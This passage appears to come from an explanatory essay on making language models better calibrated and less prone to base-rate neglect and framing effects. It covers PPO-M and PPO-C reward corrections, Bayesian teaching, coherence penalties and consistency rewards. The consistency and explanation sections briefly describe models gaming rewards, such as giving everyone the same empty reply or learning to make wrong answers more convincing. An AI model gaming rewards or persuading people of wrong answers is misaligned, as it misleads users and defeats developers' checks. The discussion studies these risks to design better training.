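The third column gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% means that confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On common-sense questions, the model became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but its calibration error did not fall, so a user could trust how it ranked its answers by confidence more than the percentages themselves.

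Before training, the model mostly stated a confidence of 8 or above, but afterwards it used much more of the scale. The medical result is encouraging for questions like the patient's, though an exam question with a correct option is easier to score than a conversation. None of these tests measured base-rate neglect.

### Two ways to correct a reward model's taste for confidence

Most preference data has no answer key, so a developer cannot add a Brier term to the reward. Leng and colleagues found that reward models favour high confidence scores even on bad answers, and designed two remedies that need only the usual preference labels.

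PPO-M retrains the reward model. It takes a labelled pair and makes two copies of each answer, one with a random high confidence score and one with a random low score. The reward model then learns from this loss:

loss = −log logistic(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log logistic(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

R is the reward. The loss falls when the reward model gives higher scores to high confidence on the chosen answer and to low confidence on the rejected one.

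PPO-C leaves the reward model as it is and changes the calculation during tuning. It removes the confidence statement, scores the remaining answer, and compares that score r with a running average of recent scores. With s as the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, the adjusted reward is:

r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Suppose the running average is 1.0 and an answer scores 1.5. If the model stated 90% confidence, the adjusted reward is 1.5 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.9, and if it stated 10%, the reward is 1.1. If the answer scores only 0.5, stating 90% confidence lowers the reward to 0.1, and stating 10% raises it to 0.9.

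Leng and colleagues report that PPO-M reduced Llama 3 8B's calibration error by 6.44 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points, to 77.0%. The accuracy gain is relative to a model that was also asked for its confidence during tuning, but was tuned with an uncorrected reward model. PPO-C did better than PPO-M where the uncorrected reward had harmed calibration most. When the model answered directly, PPO-C cut calibration error from 0.222 to 0.046 on common-sense questions and from 0.548 to 0.349 on questions about popular misconceptions.

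Even so, 0.349 is a large error, and on the misconceptions the PPO-C model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested both methods on trivia and found errors of 0.326 for PPO-M and 0.361 for PPO-C, close to the 0.346 of their own untrained model. The three models differed in accuracy, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives little reason to expect the improvement to transfer.

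The formulas suggest one cause. PPO-C's adjustment changes linearly with stated confidence, so an above-average answer always gets the highest reward at 100% and a below-average one at 0%. A model that followed this incentive fully would never state 70%. PPO-M also sorts answers into good and bad, and does nothing to favour stating 70% for an answer with a 70% chance of being right. Neither method is a proper scoring rule, although both discourage confidence in answers that the reward model scores poorly.

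Both methods rely on raters to judge which answers are good, and this is a more serious limit for biased reasoning. If raters chose the 90% reply to the medical question, PPO-M would teach the reward model to score that reply higher when it expresses high confidence, and the 9% reply higher when it expresses low confidence. PPO-C would do much the same if the 90% reply scored above average. These methods can correct overconfidence while making a model more confident in raters' other mistakes.

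### Learning from an ideal Bayesian

A developer can also show a model how an ideal reasoner would respond. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) built a flight-booking game in which an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. Over five rounds, the assistant must infer how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. The game has only 624 possible users, so a program can apply Bayes' rule exactly and recommend the best flight given the evidence so far.

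The researchers trained copies of a model on this program's recommendations and other copies on the flights the users really wanted. The program was often wrong, especially in early rounds, but its guesses were better training material than the correct answers. These are final-round results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Task | No extra training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the program's guesses |
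|---|---|---|---|
| Flights (training task) | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

The ideal program itself scored 81% on flights. The difference probably arises because early correct answers depend on facts the assistant cannot yet know. A model trained to copy those answers has to learn from answers it could only have guessed by luck, while the program's guesses reflect what the evidence supports. Similarly, in the medical question, a single patient's outcome is a much noisier training signal than the 9% figure.

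The transfer to web shopping is impressive because the products and descriptions look nothing like a list of flights, and an ideal Bayesian program for shopping would be hard to write. The training also helped with 500 real people, whose choices did not always match their stated preferences. Qiu and colleagues got similar results when they trained with DPO, so preference tuning need not interfere with good probabilistic reasoning.

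*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the same models had learned more than a good imitation. The model trained on guesses agreed with the ideal program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the one trained on correct answers. When it disagreed, it favored the program's second choice far more than its third. The researchers could also extract estimates of the user's preferences from the model's internal activity, and these resembled the program's. Copying these estimates into the model trained on correct answers improved its recommendations, but not to the level of the model trained on guesses. Training on guesses therefore seems to have taught the model both to form better beliefs and to use them better, at least for flights.

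It is less clear whether this training would correct base-rate neglect. The ideal program started by treating every kind of user as equally likely, so the training data contained no rare cases for a model to overlook. The original models also made a different mistake. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* gives the example of a model that assumes everyone wants the cheapest option. That model relies too much on what is common and too little on the individual, whereas the person who answers 90% to the medical question gives too little weight to what is common. All the tests of transfer involved inferring somebody's preferences, and a question with a stated base rate would be a harder and more relevant test.

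Bayes' rule determines how to update a belief but not what the ideal reasoner should want, so a developer also has to choose that. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of GPT-4o on computed solutions to economic games. One set of solutions maximised the player's own gain, and the other also gave weight to what would happen if everyone acted alike. The effects carried over to new settings. Both versions endorsed self-driving cars that save the most lives, but the self-interested version became less willing to buy one when family members would be at risk.

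### Rewards for consistency

A framing effect has no right answer to check, but a program can compare a model's answers with each other. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes penalties based on theorems from decision theory. According to one of them, a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if no set of bets against it is certain to win.

Suppose a model gives a 5% chance that Linda is a bank teller and a 15% chance that she is a feminist bank teller. An opponent can buy a $1 bet on "bank teller" from the model for 5 cents and sell it a $1 bet on "feminist bank teller" for 15 cents. If Linda is a feminist bank teller, the payouts cancel, and if she is not a bank teller, neither bet pays. The opponent keeps 10 cents in both cases, and gains another dollar if she is a bank teller but not a feminist. The stakes total $2, so the guaranteed profit is 5 cents per dollar staked,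 which gives a penalty of 0.05. The penalty would be zero if the model had given "bank teller" a probability of at least 15%.

The penalty requires no labels and catches the conjunction fallacy whenever the model gives both probabilities. But Andrews warns that coherence is not enough for good behaviour. The model could remove the penalty by raising the probability of the single event when it should lower that of the conjunction. Likewise, a model that gives 90% for the medical question could become coherent by using a figure of 47% for the share of tested people who have the disease, unless the reward also requires it to use the stated 1%.

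A similar penalty would work for the two patients who describe the same operation, one in terms of survival and the other in terms of death. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines consistency training as reducing the distance between a model's outputs for related prompts, without labelled answers. A simple version would give each recommendation the average of its rewards under both wordings. If 70% of raters favoured the operation when they read "survive" and 40% when they read "die", its reward advantages would be 0.85 and −0.41, which average 0.22. With λ = 0.1 and equal starting odds, the ideal tuned model would recommend the operation 90% of the time under either wording. Without the averaging, it would recommend the operation almost always under the "survive" wording and about 2% of the time under the "die" wording.

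The advice would then be consistent but not necessarily good. A model that always recommended surgery, or one that gave everyone the same empty reply, would satisfy the consistency requirement as well as a model that weighed the risks. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewards similar answers to paraphrased questions and, for open-ended questions, drops the accuracy reward. It relies on a small KL penalty (λ = 0.05) to keep the model from exploiting the reward.

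Consistency in one respect also may not carry over to another. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers trained a model using rewards it assigned to its own moral arguments. After training, reordering the options changed its verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas in 6.6% of pairs, down from 14.3%. But it accepted the user's framing in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%. Without any training, a few examples in the prompt made its verdicts similarly consistent across option orders but greatly increased how often it accepted the user's framing.

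A developer therefore needs to train and test on the kind of rewording that matters. Average accuracy isn't a sufficient test, because a model that gets every question right under one wording and wrong under the other has 50% accuracy but no consistency. *FramingQA* (2026) found that models with moderate accuracy in law, medicine and finance could have almost no consistency.

Deciding which prompts ought to get the same answer is also hard. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, rewrote legal, medical and moral cases with different emphasis but the same facts, and models changed their decisions 28.6% of the time. Ordinary paraphrases changed between 11% and 23% of decisions, depending on the model and the material, so much of this was general instability. One rewrite turned "a post with harmful ideology" into "a contested idea raising an open debate". A reader could reasonably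 think those describe different posts, and rewarding a model for treating them alike would teach it to ignore relevant information. Swapping "90% survive" for "10% die" is much safer because the two are mathematically equivalent.

Telling a model to disregard the framing is not a reliable substitute for training. Hwang and colleagues found that existing fixes of this sort made models more sensitive to the framing. Their own method, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, reduced the framing's effect.

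### Questions without an answer key

Replies to most chat assistant requests can't be scored simply as 1 or 0. A reply about a test result may contain one checkable figure among several paragraphs of advice, and a reply about whether to change jobs may contain none. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that an AI judge or a reward model trained on human preferences could judge correctness instead. An AI judge might work for the medical question, but a reward model would reintroduce the raters' mistakes. The Brier term would then train the model to state the probability that its reply will please a rater, which could be high for the 90% reply.

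For mixed replies, a developer can check the part that has an answer, add a bonus if it is right, and leave the rest to raters. The bonus has to exceed the largest reward advantage that raters' preferences give a wrong answer. If 60% of raters prefer the 90% reply, its reward advantage is 0.405. A bonus of 1 for the right figure would put the 9% reply ahead by 0.595, and with λ = 0.1 and equal starting odds, the ideal tuned model would give the 9% reply 99.7% of the time. If 80% of raters preferred the wrong reply, its advantage would be 1.39, and the same bonus would leave the model giving the right figure only 2% of the time.

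Another option is to discard every reply with the wrong figure before raters see them. Raters would then compare only correct replies and judge which explanation was clearest or kindest. This is stricter than a bonus, since a wrong reply can't win even if most raters would prefer it. It requires a reliable checker and a model that gets the figure right often enough to supply two correct replies.

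Users may still dislike a model trained this way. Leng and colleagues provide the best available sign that calibration need not make a model unpopular. They tested their models on two chat benchmarks. Llama 3 8B with PPO-M scored 8.05 out of 10 on one, compared with 8.00 for ordinary RLHF, and 14.1% on the other, compared with 14.6%. But these benchmarks consist of general requests, so they are weak evidence of how a worried patient would react to an unexpected number or an admission of doubt.

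### Making the right answer the preferred one

Correct and popular answers no longer conflict if a good explanation makes people prefer the correct one. For the medical question, the obvious explanation to try uses natural frequencies, which are counts of people rather than percentages. Counts help people solve such problems, but Stanovich and West's participants mostly kept their answers after reading a Bayesian explanation. No study discussed here has asked raters to choose between a reply that uses counts to reach the correct answer of 9% and an equally fluent reply that says 90%.

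Besides counting, a reply could acknowledge that the positive result matters, since it raises the chance of disease from 1% to about 9%. A bare "9%" can sound as if the test meant nothing. The reply could then explain that the tempting 90% is the share of sick people who test positive, not the share of people testing positive who are sick. It could also recommend a second test. If the two tests' errors were independent, another positive result would raise the odds tenfold again, from 10:99 to 100:99, a probability of about 50%. Recommending a second test also gives the patient something to do, which may be much of why people like the 90% reply.

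One persuasive explanation of the correct answer could be enough to change what a model learns. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the incorrect 90% reply to a bare statement of 9%, but 70% prefer a full explanation of the 9% answer to the 90% reply. If the 90% reply has a reward of 0, the bare statement has a reward of −0.41 and the full explanation 0.85. When all three start out equally likely and λ is 0.1, the ideal tuned model gives the full explanation more than 99.9% of the time, even without a bonus for correctness. Developers could therefore help by including good explanations in the instruction-tuning examples, so that the model writes them often enough for raters to reward them.

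Training a model to write explanations that people approve of is risky unless something else checks the answer, because the training can also make wrong answers more convincing. A developer should also test whether readers understood the explanation, for example by giving them a problem in which the disease is common and the correct probability is high. Readers who had only learned to distrust positive tests would get it wrong.

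Explanation helps less when people disagree about the standard itself. A reply about the operation can state that 90 of every 100 patients survive and 10 die, whichever figure the patient mentioned. Both patients then have the same facts, but one may still accept the risk and the other refuse it without either making a mistake.
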